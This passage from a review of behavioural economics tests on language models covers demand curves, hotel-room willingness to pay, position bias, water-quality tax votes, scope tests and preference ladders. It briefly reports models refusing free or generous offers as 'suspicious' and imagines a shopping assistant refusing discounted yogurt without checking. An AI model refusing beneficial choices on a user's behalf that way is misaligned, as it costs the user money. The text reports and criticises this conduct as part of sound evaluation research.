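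Another approach is to show the model all the prices at once. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) gives GPT-5 mini a description of an H&M customer, a pair of jeans and a list of prices, and asks for the probability of a purchase at each. This makes it clear that only the price differs, but it also reveals what is being tested, and the model can pass just by writing the probabilities in descending order. Müller reports a similar worry about surveys of people, who become unusually sensitive to price when they are asked the same question again with only the price changed.

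### The retest on newer models

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the grocery test and asked the models to reason before answering. With the original question, GPT-4o produced an inverted-U curve, as its smaller version had. Its written reasoning described a price of zero as a possible mistake, so the simulated customer declined to buy. This explains the refusals at zero, but not a curve that still rises when the zero price is left out.

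Kong and colleagues then added a short introduction before the question, explaining that the study varied prices from 0% to 200% of the regular price and that this question's price was one of those values. Purchases now fell steadily, from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest, and the reasoning treated a product priced at zero as free. A further hint about how to reason made no clear difference.

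Kong and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1. All five failed with the original question and passed with the introduction. Kong and colleagues read the human demand curve off Gui and Toubia's published graph, so their comparison is better evidence about direction than about exact shares. The newest model dates from August 2025, and later ones may do better without the introduction.

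The retest also removes one doubt about Gui and Toubia's remedy. Kong and colleagues kept the original question and gave no range in dollars, so neither the expert role nor a known midpoint was necessary to correct the slope. But telling a model in the introduction that the price is under study may still prompt it to recall the law of demand and answer accordingly. Researchers keep human subjects ignorant of an experiment's design so that the subjects don't supply the result they think the researcher wants.

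### What a wrong slope can mean

A model whose purchases rise with the price may be faulty, or the question may have let other things change along with the price. In the grocery test, adding a few sentences of explanation made purchases fall as the price rose in all five models, which is strong evidence that the question was much of the problem. If purchases had still risen with the price after the explanation, for familiar products that people buy less of at higher prices, a fault in the model would have been the better diagnosis.

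Before blaming the model, a tester can easily separate the two cases by asking it for the unstated facts at a low price and at a high one. If its answers differ, stating the most relevant facts or describing the experiment should reduce the problem. Some designs leave the model less to guess. *PriceBench* (2026) measures the effects of price and review score separately in hotel bookings, and Alexander and Kling describe the household and the policy in their tax vote.

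Whether the prompt should explain the experiment depends on what the model is for. A firm that wants to predict the effect of a price change should use the prompt with the explanation, because it needs the answer to the "set to" question. A shopping assistant will see prices without any such explanation, and those prices may be informative. Yogurt at a fifth of its usual price, for example, is often close to its expiry date. It makes sense for the assistant to check the date, but refusing the yogurt without checking will cost its user money, even if the same model gives a perfect demand curve when the experiment is explained.

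## Inferring direction from choices between products

In the tests described so far, the experimenter changed one thing and looked at one answer, but real offers usually differ in several ways at once. A sensible traveler could choose either a hotel room with a harbor view or a cheaper one without it, so a single choice between them can't show whether a model responds in the right direction. Over hundreds of choices, though, a model that treats a view as desirable should pick rooms with a view more often than we would expect from their prices and other features. A statistical fit can estimate this tendency separately for each attribute, and the directional check is whether the estimate has the right sign.

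### From choices to money

The standard tool is the logit model. It gives each option a score, called its utility, by adding up its attributes with a weight, or coefficient, on each:

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + γ × price.

The chance of choosing option A over option B then depends on their scores:

P(A) = exp(U(A)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))].

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The fitting program searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. β should be positive for an attribute that everyone wants more of and negative for one that everyone wants less of, such as travel time. The price coefficient γ should also be negative.

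To turn a coefficient into money, improve attribute k by one unit and raise the price by w. The score changes by βₖ + γw, which is zero when

w = −βₖ/γ.

This w is the WTP for the attribute.

For example, in a study of hotel rooms described below, GPT-4o has a coefficient of 7.44 for access to the hotel's club and −0.5515 for each HK$100 of price, so its WTP for the club is HK$100 × 7.44/0.5515, or HK$1,349 a night (about US$175). If two rooms are otherwise identical and the one with club access costs HK$800 more, that room's score is higher by 7.44 − 4.41 = 3.03, and the formula gives it a 95% chance of being chosen. If it costs HK$1,600 more, the chance falls to 20%.

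The ratio makes sense only if γ is clearly negative. If γ is zero, no price rise can cancel the improvement, so the WTP is undefined. If γ is just below zero, the ratio is enormous. If γ were +0.5515 in the example, the WTP would be −HK$1,349 even though the club's coefficient is still positive. The negative sign would come from the response to price, not from a dislike of the club. A model that both avoided the club and preferred high prices could have a WTP of +HK$1,349, the same as a sensible model, because the two faults cancel out. A tester therefore needs to check the sign of γ before dividing by it.

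### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

Manon Reusens and three colleagues at the University of Antwerp used this method in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They took seven room attributes from a 2015 survey of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan, combined them into 480 possible rooms, and split these at random into 240 pairs. They prompted the model to act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions and required it to answer A or B.

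They report full results for three models. In all three, every desirable attribute had a positive coefficient and price had a negative one, and this remained true when they swapped the two rooms in each pair. A few coefficients were too small to distinguish from zero, including GPT-4o's for the view in the original order. The table shows the implied WTP in Hong Kong dollars, with the survey's figures for people in the last column:

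| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

For club access, the models' figures are about two to four times the human one. The gap is wider for free cancellation, where Llama's figure is 13 times the human one. But all three models valued the view and a higher floor less than people did. Llama's figures for club access and cancellation are extrapolations, because no two rooms in the study differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

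Part of the club's high value came from its description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut these details and mentioned only access to the club, the WTP fell by about half in all three models. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbor view, its WTP nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. They treat both changes as framing, but breakfast is a real benefit, and a traveler who didn't know about it should also pay less for the club.

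A coefficient summarizes all 240 choices, so it can have the right sign even if the model sometimes picks a room that is worse in every way. One room dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on everything, in 19% of all possible pairs of the 480 rooms, so a random set of 240 pairs should contain about 45 such pairs. The model's choices in those pairs would directly test whether it picks the better room, but Reusens and colleagues report only the fitted coefficients.

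Some prompts also described the user. When the user was on a business trip fully paid for by their company, Gemini's WTP for club access came out at HK$92,562, although the most expensive room in the study cost HK$3,200. Price barely affected Gemini's choices, which is reasonable when someone else pays, so γ was close to zero and dividing by it gave an absurdly large WTP. When the prompt also included three past choices in which this user had taken the more expensive room, γ became positive. That is the wrong sign for an ordinary buyer, but the model may have correctly copied the pattern it was shown.

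### The models left out

Reusens and colleagues tested four more models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku. They left these out of the results because of three recurring problems: fits that explained little of the models' choices, models that took the first room regardless of what it offered, and positive coefficients on price. They don't say which model had which problem, except that Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room.

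Excluding these models was right for estimating WTP, since the ratio would have been meaningless. For a directional check, though, it removes the failures. A positive price coefficient was one of the grounds for exclusion, so the remaining models all have negative ones. A reader who looks only at the tables will see three models out of three with the right signs, when the full count is three out of seven. Reusens and colleagues are open about the exclusions, and they advise against using small models as travel assistants. Listing each excluded model with the reason would still be more informative, because ignoring the rooms is a different fault from choosing higher prices.

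Llama 3.2 3B put seven Lenovo laptops in perfect order when Li, Fan and Hong asked for their prices one at a time, but it did not have the same success when choosing between two options.

### Position bias and swapped order

Position bias can look like good or bad judgment when each pair appears in only one order. A model that always answers A passes every check if the tester always lists the better room first, and fails every check if the better room is always second. Showing each pair twice, with the options swapped, fixes this because a model that responds to the rooms will change its letter, while one that responds only to position will repeat it.

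The fits by Reusens and colleagues include a constant for option B, which captures any general preference for one position. For Llama 3.3 70B the constant was −1.98, so the model would choose the second of two identical rooms only about 12% of the time. Dividing the constant by the price coefficient converts this preference to money. Being listed first helped a room as much as a HK$957 discount, which is more than the surveyed guests would pay for a harbor view. For Gemini, the equivalent discount was only HK$103.

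*PriceBench* first checks for position bias. It is an independent researcher's web page, published only under the GitHub account name "pashasan". It covers 29 models and uses profiles of 179 real New York hotels, priced from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each model faced 1,800 choices between two hotels, each shown in both orders, and most also faced choices among three.

One model gave no usable answers. Five others chose the first hotel almost every time: Llama 3.2 1B (100%), Mistral 7B (99.5%), Qwen3 0.6B (98.5%), and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (88.2% each). The page labels these models "position-locked" and excludes them from the rest of the analysis, but it lists their names and rates, so readers can count them as failures.

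The cutoff of 85% is somewhat arbitrary. Mistral-Nemo 12B, at 80.7%, remained in the analysis with a warning. The two models excluded at 88.2% still chose another hotel about one time in eight, and if they did so mainly when that hotel was much better, their choices did depend on the hotels.

Position bias also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first room in the Hong Kong study, chose the first hotel only 60% to 65% of the time in *PriceBench*. *PriceBench* lists each hotel's attributes under labels, while Reusens and colleagues described the rooms in sentences, which may explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that a model without position bias in one format will have none in another.

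### Reversals that a single coefficient hides

Of the 23 models that remained in *PriceBench*, 21 had clearly negative price coefficients, though their sizes varied widely. The fit uses the logarithm of price, so GPT-5.4's coefficient of −7.02 means that doubling a hotel's price divides the odds of choosing it by about 130. With Qwen3 30B-A3B's coefficient of −0.40, doubling the price reduces the odds by only about a quarter.

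Gemma3 1B had a coefficient of +0.13, which is the wrong sign. But its p-value was 0.09, so a model with no response to price would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero 9% of the time. Phi-2 had a coefficient of −0.07, with a p-value of 0.41. Neither result shows sensitivity to price or a reversal, so it would be misleading to count Gemma3 1B as wrong and Phi-2 as right based on the signs of their coefficients.

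In a second fit, *PriceBench* sorts the prices into ten equal groups and estimates a separate score for each, which allows the effect of price to change direction across the range. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini, preferred hotels in the second or third cheapest group to those in the cheapest, which ran from about $45 to $120. The preference was strongest in GPT-5.4 Nano, which would choose a hotel from the second group over one from the cheapest about 65% of the time if the other measured attributes were equal. Its overall price coefficient was still clearly negative, so a tester who looked only at that coefficient would have missed the reversal.

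The page attributes the bump to models treating a very low price as a sign of poor quality. That may be right, but each hotel's price varied only within its own range, so the cheapest group contained only certain hotels. The fit adjusts for stars, review score, cancellation, breakfast and bed type, but not for neighborhood, so some models may have been avoiding a location rather than reacting to the price.

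In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) found stranger reversals when they asked six models to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for the user having to wait, walk, go hungry or receive an electric shock. They varied the reward from €0.10 to €1,000 and sampled five answers to each offer at temperature 1. They then fitted a logit curve to the answers and defined the "price of inconvenience" as the reward at which the model would accept half the time. For an hour's wait, this price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

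Most of the models switched from refusing to accepting at a fairly sharp point, and then kept accepting as the reward rose. But some refused exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 after accepting slightly less. DeepSeek-V3 did this for waiting and Llama 3.3 70B for hunger. The prompt gave every reward in euros and cents, so €100 would have appeared as "100 euros and 0 cents". This odd wording might have contributed to the refusals, though Cedro and colleagues don't test it. Every model also undervalued or refused money offered for no inconvenience in at least one of the four situations, such as €1,000 to wait zero minutes. When asked why, models often called the offer suspicious, much as GPT-4o suspected a mistake when groceries were free.

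The price of inconvenience reflects none of this, because the fitted curve must either rise or fall throughout and so smooths over a refusal at €100. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, both kinds of refusal became less common, but the switch from refusing to accepting became less sharp.

### How wording moves the estimate

Cedro and colleagues also found that the threshold depended heavily on how they asked the question. Llama 3.3 70B accepted an hour's wait for €0.96 in English but refused every reward up to €1,000 in Chinese. Translation changes every word of a prompt, so this may be an extreme test. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024, since rewritten with newer models) tested much smaller changes. One question offered a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question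 raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the models, so random sampling did not cause the shifts.

To compare such effects with a real change in price, Mohammadi combined ten harmless edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon, with a $150 change in the first flight's price. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the total effect among the changes by averaging what each one adds over every possible order. In each of Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the price change received a smaller share than the edits combined on eight of the 16 flight questions. In each of the two Gemma models, it received a larger share on 12 of the 16.

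Mohammadi then estimated the willingness to pay for an hour saved under each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, and reported an estimate only if the price coefficient was negative and at least twice its standard error in magnitude.

| Model | Original wording | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $54.59 | $49.78 | $64.54 |
| Muse Glimmer | $60.85 | $46.95 | $85.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $50.94 | $44.09 | $56.51 |
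| Gemma 4 12B | $50.83 | $45.24 | $59.78 |

The amounts varied, by a factor of 1.8 for Muse Glimmer, but the direction stayed the same. All four models met the condition on price in every combination, and a saved hour always had a positive value. In the ten questions where one flight dominated the other, every model also gave the better flight a probability above 90%. The direction was less consistent for smartphones, where Muse Glimmer failed the condition on price in 185 of 2,048 wordings, so none of those wordings would have produced a usable WTP.

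The estimated amounts may also depend on the particular products compared. The two fares differed by $150 and the travel times by three hours, or $50 per hour, which is close to most of the estimates. The hotels differed by $90 and six miles, or $15 per mile, and the models' WTP was $12 to $17. The phones differed by $300 and 384 GB, or $0.78 per gigabyte, and the WTP was $0.68 to $0.98. The design doesn't force this match, as Mohammadi points out, and describing the customer as budget-conscious cut the value of an hour to about $25 in both Gemma models. But without such a description, the models may have given the two differences about equal weight. If so, fares $300 apart would put the value of an hour near $100, and every sign would still be correct.

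## Testing response to cost, quantity and income

A model can often rank laptops, hotel rooms and flights correctly by recalling their listed prices. This is less of a concern in the experiment by Alexander and Kling, because nobody sells cleaner river basins. They asked six models how a household should vote on policies to improve water quality, and used one set of votes to test the response to cost, the amount of the good and the household's income.

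### Nine policies and an adviser

The questions come from a survey that Vossler, Kling and four colleagues published in 2023. They showed 2,000 households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins maps of nearby and distant watersheds, and asked about annual taxes of $20 to $750 for cleaning them up (Barncard 2023, *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*). The survey graded water on six levels, from Level 1 (a natural state) to Level 6 (extreme degradation). Alexander and Kling kept the survey's wording but withheld the scale's published name, so that a model would be less likely to recognize the study and recall its results.

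Each policy makes one of three improvements in one of three areas. A "one-level" policy raises every place by one level. "Minimum Level 3" raises every place worse than Level 3 to that level, and "minimum Level 2" does the same for Level 2, which is a higher standard. The area is the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, or the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger than either watershed. Alexander and Kling tested these nine policies at ten annual taxes from $20 to $3,000 and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000, sampling ten votes for each combination. That makes 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in all, of which two were unreadable. The models could reason freely before voting Yes or No.

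The prompt asks the model to advise a family of four, so a reversal is a mistake rather than a preference. If the model recommends a small cleanup for a tax of $1,200 a year but rejects a larger one that includes it for the same tax, the family gets less for its money.

### What should move the votes

Besides falling as the tax rises, the share of Yes votes should reflect the amount of the good, which gives two rules. Write W for the model's WTP on the family's behalf. Minimum Level 2 does everything that minimum Level 3 does and more, so in any one area:

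W(minimum Level 2) ≥ W(minimum Level 3).

The one-level policy has no fixed place in this order. It would improve a Level 3 stream, which minimum Level 3 leaves alone, but it would raise a Level 5 stream only to Level 4. The other rule compares areas, with the improvement held the same:

W(whole region) ≥ W(home watershed).

WTP should also rise with income, since a richer family gives up less important things to pay the same tax. A watershed that doesn't contain the family's home should be worth less to it than one that does. These two expectations are less strict than the others. A family might care most about a distant river where it spends its summers, but a family that likes clean water has no reason to pay more for less of it. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions for income and for the whole region before they collected the votes to test them.

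### Reading a value off the votes

WTP is the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes are Yes. Only ten taxes are tested, so two policies can easily get the same WTP, and a tie passes any test that requires one policy to be valued "at least as much" as the other.

If at least half the votes are still Yes at $3,000, the WTP is above that amount. When only one of two policies is above it, their order is still clear. When both are, either could be worth more, so Alexander and Kling left the comparison unscored. For the home and distant watersheds, for example, they scored only 33 of the 54 possible comparisons across the six models. A model that votes Yes to almost everything has few comparisons left to fail, so if its votes don't respond to the tax, passing the other tests is weak evidence that its valuations are sensible.

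The second measure is the tax at which a logit curve fitted to the votes gives a 50% chance of a Yes. It can detect differences smaller than the gap between two taxes. But both measures use the same votes, so their agreement is only weak support for either.

### Which models passed

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted Yes in every first-round draw for a family earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years, or $15,000 in total. At that tax, GPT-4o mini voted Yes 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra voted Yes 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o fell in between. They responded to the tax when the policy covered a distant watershed, but recommended cleaning up the family's own watershed at almost any price. The newer and larger models did better, regardless of which company made them.

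A habit of voting Yes could explain the flat curves. Alexander and Kling always listed No before Yes and didn't test the reverse order, though they plan to. A preference for the first option would have produced No votes, so it can't be the cause, but a preference for the last option or for agreeing could be. Haiku did respond somewhat, though. At an income of $35,000, it must have voted No more than half the time at some tax, because otherwise it wouldn't have received a score. It also produced the study's only violation of the rule on minimum levels at that income, but the violation was small enough to be noise.

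GPT-4o mini may also respond weakly to sums of money in general. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes asking models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The fitted curves raise the amount to a power, ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling, and if ρ is 0, the amount makes no difference. Across nine models, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. For GPT-4o mini it was at most 0.03, which means a sum 60 times larger would feel at most about 13% stronger. A bias toward answering Yes can't explain this result, because the task had no Yes option. But the sums were much smaller than a $3,000 tax, so the result is only suggestive about the votes.

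No model stated a higher value for the distant watershed than for the home one in the 33 scored comparisons, and willingness to pay (WTP) never fell as income rose in the 69 scored for income. Only the whole-region test separated the models. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison on that test, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put the region below the home watershed in five of their combined eight.

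Sonnet 4.5 failed most clearly when advising a family with an income of $35,000 on minimum Level 3. Its estimated WTP was $1,620 for the home watershed but only $919 for the region that contains it. At a tax of $1,200, it would usually tell the family to accept the smaller cleanup and refuse the larger. This gap is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's failures could be, so counting them overstates the evidence against GPT-4o.

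Timing may also have affected some of the passes. At $75,000, Alexander and Kling collected the votes on single watersheds about a week before those on the region. They accessed Sonnet 5 and Terra through model names without version dates, so the companies could have changed the models in between. This problem doesn't affect the votes at $35,000, where both models passed all three regional comparisons.

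### How large the values were

The table gives the logit estimates for the two newest models at an income of $75,000, next to the average values from the human survey.

| Area | Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home watershed | One level | $1,155 | $1,623 | $316 |
| Home watershed | Minimum Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,184 | $217 |
| Home watershed | Minimum Level 2 | $1,808 | $3,156 | $492 |
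| Distant watershed | One level | $462 | $925 | $165 |
| Distant watershed | Minimum Level 3 | $485 | $541 | $95 |
| Distant watershed | Minimum Level 2 | $651 | $801 | $225 |
| Whole region | One level | $1,463 | $2,066 | $300 |
| Whole region | Minimum Level 3 | $1,058 | $1,747 | $207 |
| Whole region | Minimum Level 2 | $1,753 | $3,156 | $463 |

On average, Sonnet 5's values are about four times the human values, and Terra's are about six times. Terra's two figures of $3,156 are extrapolations beyond the highest tax. The human figures are in 2021 dollars and average over watersheds of different sizes, so the comparison is approximate, but inflation can't explain gaps this large.

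The models also differed from people in how strongly they responded to the standard of cleanup. People valued minimum Level 2 at more than twice as much as minimum Level 3 in every area. For Sonnet 5, the ratio was between 1.3 and 1.7. Both sets of valuations pass, because the rule depends only on which value is larger.

Two of Sonnet 5's three estimates are lower for the region than for the home watershed, a reversal that the coarser scoring didn't show. The differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show a fault, but they also don't show that the rest of the region added anything to its estimates, except perhaps for the one-level policy. The human averages are slightly lower for the region in all three cases, also within the margin of error. So people, too, seem to have valued cleaning up the whole region about the same as cleaning up their own watershed.

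The response to income was in the right direction but unusually strong. Economists measure it by an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which WTP rises when income rises by 1%:

e = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Y₂/Y₁),

where Y is income. For Sonnet 5 and Terra, the step from $35,000 to $75,000 gave elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. The income slightly more than doubles, so an elasticity of 1.0 means that WTP does too, while 2.2 means that it grows more than fivefold. Surveys of people usually find elasticities well below one. An adviser that recommended spending a fixed share of income would have an elasticity of exactly one, so that simple rule can't explain the higher figures.

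It is less clear that a high elasticity is wrong. Some critics of human surveys have argued that a clean environment is a luxury, so WTP for it should have an elasticity above one. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, replies that this confuses two measures. Purchases of a luxury grow faster than income when buyers choose how much to have. Here everyone gets the same cleanup, and under most plausible assumptions WTP for it should respond much less to income. If Carson is right, the models' elasticities are suspect as well as unlike people's. But WTP should rise with income on either view, so a directional check can't show which is right.

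### Asking for the maximum tax

Haiku voted for taxes much higher than the maximums it named when asked directly. Its median answers ranged from $400 to $1,200, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini had the same problem. Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models for these maximums in an earlier round, for a family earning $100,000. The votes for a family earning $75,000 make the contradiction worse, because a poorer family should be willing to pay less.

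The stated maximums also depended on whether the models could reason before answering. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it gave only a dollar amount, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. An answer near $600 could become one near $1,700 for the same policy and family.

People also give different values when the format of a question changes, and Carson argues that they should. If a survey may influence what the government does, and everyone would have to pay the resulting tax, a Yes or No vote gives respondents good reason to answer truthfully, while other formats reward other strategies. This defense is hard to apply to a model, which never pays the tax. Alexander and Kling leave open whether a model's advice would change if it believed that someone would act on it.

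### People and scope tests

Economists had argued for decades about what a failed scope test means before anyone gave one to a language model. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, studied why scope tests fail. Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for goods that have no market. The researchers asked 617 property owners in northern Wisconsin to value a smaller and a larger version of several environmental goods, in separate telephone interviews.

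On average, the owners would pay $107 to protect water quality in one well-known chain of lakes and $260 to protect it in all 2,300-plus lakes in two counties, including the chain. These averages pass the test, but only 41% of individual owners gave a higher figure for all the lakes. For biodiversity, even the averages fail, at $173 for the two counties and $125 for all of northern Wisconsin, which contains them. The owners would pay $42 to have 300 wolves and $40 to have 800.

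Respondents gave sensible explanations in follow-up interviews. One who offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800 thought that the larger number would turn the public against wolves. For that respondent more wolves were not better, so the pair was not a proper test of dominance. An economist on the team said, "These people aren't showing scope, but they aren't stupid." The lake answers are harder to explain. One woman said she gave a higher figure for the chain than for all the lakes because "The chain is where my house is." That is a good reason to value the chain highly, but protecting all the lakes would have protected hers too.

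Carson notes that many people doubt a government will deliver a very large project, so they may value a big promise less than a small one. This might excuse a lower value for the larger cleanup, since an adviser could have the same doubt about a region 25 times the size of a watershed. Casting the model as an adviser rules out odd tastes but not unstated beliefs like this one. A prompt could address such beliefs by stating that each policy is certain to succeed.

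### Does a failure discredit the survey?

Hausman (2012), in another article titled *Contingent Valuation*, calls the method hopeless and thinks that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". Insensitivity to scope is one of the three main complaints, according to a summary by the OECD. But Carson counts 30 tests in which separate groups saw different amounts of a good and gave answers that varied with the amount. In two large in-person surveys, one in the United States and one in Australia, people valued the larger good at almost twice as much as the smaller one.

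The study of migratory birds that troubled Arrow and colleagues also looks less damaging now. The average values were $80, $78 and $88, from the smallest number of birds to the largest. But when Hanemann repeated the survey in 2008 with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, instead of the original percentages, which all looked small, people placed a clearly higher value on the larger number. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious* that the debate was still open.

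Later debate concerned the size of the response. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that a response can be statistically significant and still be too small. They found only three studies with results that let them judge adequacy, and they judged the response inadequate in all three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) had run one of those studies, and replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that Desvousges and colleagues had misinterpreted it.

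Desvousges and colleagues favor an adding-up test, in which the values of the parts must sum to the value of the whole. The figures for Sonnet 5 would fail a rough version of this test. One-level policies for the home watershed and one distant watershed are worth $1,155 and $462. Their sum, $1,617, exceeds the $1,463 for the whole region. The human averages fail by more, at $481 for the two watersheds and $300 for the region. But in a strict test, a family would value the distant watershed when it already had, and was paying for, the home cleanup. Neither survey included that question. Carson adds that people fail adding-up tests even with coffee and pizza, which they buy often.

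Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, prefers to report a scope elasticity, which is like the income elasticity but uses the amount of the good instead of income. In the table above, Terra's scope elasticity for minimum Level 3 is about 0.12, since an area 25 times as large raised the value by 48%. No theory gives the correct elasticity for a region where most of the added water is far from home. Still, reporting it would distinguish a model that responds a little from one that responds a lot when both pass the directional check.

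The dispute also produced a benchmark for messy voting data. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes a 2020 reply in which Desvousges and colleagues examined 15 datasets from Whitehead's own papers. In 12 of them, the share of Yes votes rose at some point as the price went up. At the highest price, between 14% and 53% of people still voted Yes. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, conceded one mistake in the original criticism but called most of the other disputed practices fairly standard. Small rises in a model's share of Yes votes as the price goes up, most of which are within sampling noise here, are therefore no worse than what economists accept from people. The 87% from GPT-4o mini and the 100% from Haiku are well above the human range.

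## Comparing graded options with a fixed alternative

In the tax votes, the model weighed each policy against a sum of money, but any other option can take the place of the money. If a model chooses option A over an unrelated option X, it should also choose an improved version, A+, over X. Choices vary from draw to draw, so the rule concerns how often the model makes them. Write P(A, X) for the share of draws in which it picks A over X. The check is then:

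P(A+, X) ≥ P(A, X).

The indirect check keeps A and A+ apart, much as the laptop test used a separate prompt to price each design. Asking the model to choose between them would be simpler, but their descriptions differ in only one respect, so the model can easily see which is better. If the model prefers A+ to A, A to X, and X to A+, its preferences go in a circle and no ranking can fit them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran this check on a large scale. Mazeika and colleagues had argued in 2025 that language models have coherent values, and that larger models have more coherent ones. Their evidence came from models' choices among a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether these preferences held up when an outcome became better or worse.

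### One hundred ladders

The comparison starts from the 510 outcomes on Mazeika's list. It excludes outcomes with no agreed direction, such as a 20% rise in the number of Hindus, and all-or-nothing events, such as the abolition of the Electoral College. It also excludes outcomes that differ only in amount, including gifts of $1 to $100 million, because the aim was to vary quality. This last exclusion is unfortunate, since almost everyone would agree that $500 is better than $100.

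For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from MINT, the lab behind the study, shows one ladder in full. Step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, step 4 is the original, "A human is happy for ten minutes," and step 7 is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

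Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited all 146 using three tests. A ladder passed the first if GPT-5.5 preferred the better of any two steps at least 95% of the time (123 passed), and the second if GPT-5.5 put all seven shuffled steps in exactly the right order (109 passed). In the third, GPT-5.5 judged ten times for each pair of neighboring steps whether anything besides the intended property had changed. Only nine ladders passed this test outright, and another 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders because they wanted strong evidence of a flaw before dropping one. One hundred ladders remained after all three tests.

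The audit is good evidence that the steps are in the right order, but weaker evidence that nothing else changes between them. In the happiness ladder, step 4 is one plain sentence, while the steps around it are longer and more elaborate.

In the main experiment, models compared each step of a ladder with the same 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. For each pairing, the researchers took 20 draws at temperature 0, ten with the ladder option first and ten with it second. The ladder option's win rate is the share of draws in which the model chose it. Each ladder gives a curve of seven win rates against each alternative, so each model produced 3,000 curves from about 420,000 answers. Six models ran both with and without reasoning before the answer, and four more ran in one mode only, for a total of 16 configurations.

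### Scoring a curve

Suppose the seven steps win 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 of their 20 contests. The win rate rises from 10% to 90%, with one small dip at step 5.

The main score is the share of curves that never decrease (p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇). The example fails because it dips. Ajayi and colleagues call this score "strict monotonicity", which is confusing because "strict" normally requires a rise at every step, while their rule allows level stretches.

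Isotonic R² measures how closely a curve follows the nearest one that never reverses. Here the nearest rising curve replaces the 50% and 45% with their average, 47.5%, and leaves the other points alone. The squared distances to that curve add up to 0.00125, and the squared distances to the curve's own mean add up to 0.4886, so

R² = 1 − 0.00125/0.4886 = 0.997.

But the researchers also fit the nearest falling curve and keep whichever R² is higher. This score doesn't measure direction, because a model with every step backward still gets a perfect 1.

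The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the ladder option tends to beat the fixed alternative more often at higher steps. For every pair of steps, it compares each of the 20 choices at the lower step with each of the 20 at the higher step. A comparison adds one point if the ladder option won only at the higher step, half a point if the two results were the same, and nothing otherwise. There are 8,400 comparisons, so a curve with no trend should total about 4,200. The example totals 5,640, about six standard deviations higher. The study reports the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend. The test treats the 20 choices as independent, but many are near copies at temperature 0, so it probably overstates the significance of some trends.

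The table shows these scores for four invented curves. The last column gives the largest fall in win rate from any step to a better one.

| Curve | Wins out of 20, steps 1 to 7 | Never decreases? | Isotonic R² | Upward trend? | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dip | 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15, 18 | No | 0.997 | Yes | 5 points |
| Large dip | 0, 0, 0, 20, 0, 20, 20 | No | 0.708 | Yes | 100 points |
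| Flat | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Yes | Undefined | No | None |
| Backward | 18, 15, 10, 9, 7, 4, 2 | No | 1.000 | No | 80 points |

### How the averages fit together

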